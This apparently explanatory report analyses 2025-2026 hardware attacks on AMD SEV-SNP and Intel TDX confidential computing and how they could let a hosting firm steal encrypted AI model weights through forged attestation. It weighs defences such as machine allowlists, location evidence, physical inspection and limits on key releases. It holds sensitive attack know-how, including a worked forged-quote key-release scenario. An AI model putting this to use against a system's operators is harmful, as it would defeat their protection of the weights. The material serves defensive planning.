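On AMD servers, a security processor inside the chip sets up SEV-SNP, signs the attestation reports, and fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. It reaches memory through the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that a family of attacks is possible because the BIOS and the hypervisor, which AMD's threat model treats as hostile, can both reconfigure that network. A write from the security processor may therefore end up in the wrong place.

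In *Fabricked* (2026), the BIOS misroutes writes so the ownership table is never set up correctly. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) makes the security processor change protected settings for the attacker, and *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) makes it use outdated copies of memory. All three attacks can forge attestation reports and switch a running VM into debug mode.

*Mior* (2026) describes a related attack, which redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attackers control. The start-up checks then pass even though part of the ownership table is still empty. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that reading and changing a VM's memory this way worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious VM's attestation reports described a harmless image. Both tests succeeded with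 ciphertext hiding on. The device can be an ordinary graphics card, which AI servers already have, so the attackers don't need to open the case.

Two more attacks target the VM's contents instead of its attestation report. *SKYFALL* describes how a hypervisor can read data that a VM leaves in the processor's cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, although they had changed the test VM's kernel to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could step through the VM to reach the same point. StackWarp, summarised in The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, lets a malicious host run its own code inside a confidential VM.

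| Attack | What the attacker must control | Chips | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | BIOS and hypervisor | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series affected | Firmware in November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | EPYC 9334 and 9135 tested | In scope, advisory issued |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 and 9135 tested | In scope, advisory issued |
| Mior | BIOS, hypervisor and a PCI Express device | EPYC 9135 tested, Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected | Security firmware dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for December |
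| Skyfall | Hypervisor | EPYC processors tested | Microcode dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for November |
| StackWarp | Host software | Zen 1 to Zen 5 affected | CVE-2025-29943 assigned |

Server makers have to build AMD's platform firmware into a BIOS update, and the host then has to install it, so many servers are probably still vulnerable to Mior. A verifier can reject those servers by requiring a minimum firmware version. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists minimum values for one version field: 29 for the 7003 series, 28 for the 8004 and 9004 series, and 5 for the 9005 series. Enforcing only these values doesn't protect against Mior, which is a separate flaw.

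AMD guards against false version numbers by preventing old firmware from deriving newer signing keys. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated this safeguard on the EPYC 7413, from the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Using software alone, they ran their own code on the security processor through a flaw in old firmware that AMD had briefly disclosed in 2021. They then extracted the secret seed from which the chip derives its keys for every version. Anyone with the seed can sign a report for firmware that the machine has never run, including fixed versions. AMD issued a security brief on the old-firmware flaw in May 2026. The developer should probably refuse to release a model key to any processor of this generation, because a version check can't detect that its seed has been extracted.

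These attacks don't carry over directly to the developer's TDX server. Schlüter and Shinde write that Staleus doesn't apply to TDX, which has no such security processor at its root, but Giersfeld and colleagues call it an open question whether other platforms have similar flaws. WhatsApp's Private Processing runs on SEV-SNP, so its protection against Meta itself depends on these fixes.

### The dispute over physical access

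AMD accepted BreakFAST and Staleus as flaws in its product because they stay within its published threat model. Intel (2025) says it doesn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for physical attacks on its server memory encryption, because it published in 2021 that this encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against someone with physical access. The statement also covers devices that can replay old data, after the security company Fortanix reported a possible attack of that kind. That was almost a year before DDRop.

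AMD takes the same position on memory aliasing in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that the company considers out of scope but fixed anyway as an extra layer of defence. A bit in the attestation report shows whether the fix is present. A vendor can therefore act on a physical attack when firmware can fix it, but firmware cannot change the memory encryption engine.

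De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. They also cite tampering during delivery and government-compelled access. Chuang and colleagues direct some of their criticism at customers. Server hardware relies on the operator for physical security, but many blockchain projects use it to avoid trusting an operator, and some let anyone with a valid quote join.

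Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model, in remarks quoted in the Ritual employee's post. She sees the technology's purpose as making compelled disclosure of customer data too expensive. She thinks a provider wouldn't order the theft of customers' data, because a single whistleblower could destroy its business.

Intel and AMD have documented the exclusion clearly, so the accusation that they hid it seems unfair. But the exclusion removes much of what a customer who distrusts the host is paying for. TDX protects the developer's weights from the hosting firm's software and from an intruder with the firm's passwords, but not reliably from a technician who has a $159 device and help from someone who controls the host's software.

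### What a forged quote does to key release

Suppose the hosting firm has extracted a server's Intel-certified key. The firm asks the broker for K-204 and receives the nonce 7310. An ordinary program then writes a quote containing that nonce, the measurements of image 8 and its own public key. The table compares this with a rogue VM that has a false MRTD.

| Condition in the release policy | Program with a stolen key | Rogue VM with a false MRTD |
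|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Pass until Intel revokes the machine's certificate | Pass |
| Freshness | The program copies the nonce | The VM copies the nonce |
| Versions | The key comes from an up-to-date machine | The machine is up to date |
| Debug | The program enters "off" | Debug mode is off |
| Software | The program copies the approved values | MRTD is false, and the VM submits the approved hashes to the RTMRs |
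| GPUs | The program forwards reports from eight genuine GPUs | The VM can do the same |
| Recipient | The HSM wraps K-204 to the program's public key | The HSM wraps K-204 to the rogue VM's public key |

The verifier, broker and HSM all work correctly, the firm gets the key, and the broker logs an ordinary release. The firm already has the encrypted weights on its disks, so it can decrypt them on any computer. Neither dual approval of the policy nor a higher FIPS level for the HSM would prevent this.

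Any warning has to come from outside the attestation evidence. For example, the broker may record a key release when no VM was due to start, or a VM may receive the key and never answer a test prompt. DDRop's debug attack leaves even fewer signs. The approved VM passes attestation with genuine evidence and receives the key, and the host then reads the weights from the VM's memory.

### Lists of approved machines

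Without a list of approved machines, an attacker who has obtained the encrypted weights could buy a used TDX server, extract its key at home and request K-204. The verifier can compare each processor's platform identifier with such a list. It should take the identifier from the Intel-signed certificate, because a forger can put anything in the other fields. If the developer's list has 40 servers, the attacker must reach one of them.

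Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists. According to the Ritual employee's post, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks already had similar restrictions on its operators or began adding them. A list helps less against the hosting firm, whose technicians can reach all 40 servers. The developer also has to know that each identifier belongs to a server in the right building, so someone it trusts should record the identifiers during installation.

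### Evidence of where a server is

Some cloud providers sign a statement that a machine is theirs. According to the post, Microsoft's Azure does, but Google's ordinary TDX virtual machines come with no such signature, so anyone could produce a matching quote by running Google's published firmware on their own TDX hardware. Google was reportedly working on a fix. Intel has specified Platform Ownership Endorsement, which would let any hosting firm sign for its own processors, but hadn't released the tools when the post appeared. AMD had announced no equivalent. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to check which provider has a given machine, but this is hard to do for thousands of servers.

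In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose a cryptographic method that ties the TDX quote to evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified, so that both must come from the same server. They built it on Google's bare-metal TDX machines and proved within a formal model that it stops an attacker from combining evidence from different computers. The proof assumes that the provider guards the hardware. They argue that the provider will do so because attacking its own servers would damage its reputation more than it could gain.

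A signature from the hosting firm shows the developer that the machine is not on a stranger's premises, but it doesn't rule out tampering with the memory modules by the firm's own staff.

### Guarded sites and inspections

A good data centre makes physical access difficult. The post describes six layers of physical access control at Google's sites. An attacker would have to get a device past them, install it and probably involve several people. This is strong protection against outsiders. Against insiders, the developer depends on how the firm supervises its technicians, but can use the contract to require that two people are present whenever someone opens a server, that the developer can check camera recordings, and that the memory slots are inspected on delivery and after repairs.

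Physical inspection matters because software may not detect an interposer. Earlier DDR5 interposers slowed the memory bus, so an unexplained drop in memory speed is worth investigating, but DDRop runs at full speed and would not cause such a drop.

### Revocation and limits on releases

Intel can revoke the certificate of a machine whose key has leaked, but someone has to discover the leak first. The developer can act faster by removing the machine from its own list as soon as the developer suspects a leak. With Intel's ownership endorsement, a factory reset would give the machine a new identity and invalidate endorsements of the old one. The hardware flaw would remain, so anyone who regained access to the machine could extract the new key too.

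The broker can also limit how often a machine can fetch a key. If server 17 may fetch K-204 only once for each start the developer has approved, a forged request uses up that release. The broker then refuses the real VM, which can't serve the model, and the theft shows up as a failed start. The firm could blame a crash and ask for another release, so the developer should investigate repeated restarts instead of approving them automatically.

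A separate data key for each server limits the damage when the servers hold different data, such as different customers' records. It does much less for one large model, because every server decrypts the same weights and one theft is enough. Adding hosting firms increases the risk, because each new site with a full copy gives an attacker another place to try. The developer can reduce the risk most by keeping its most valuable weights on a few listed machines, in buildings where it would trust the staff around a server with its case open.
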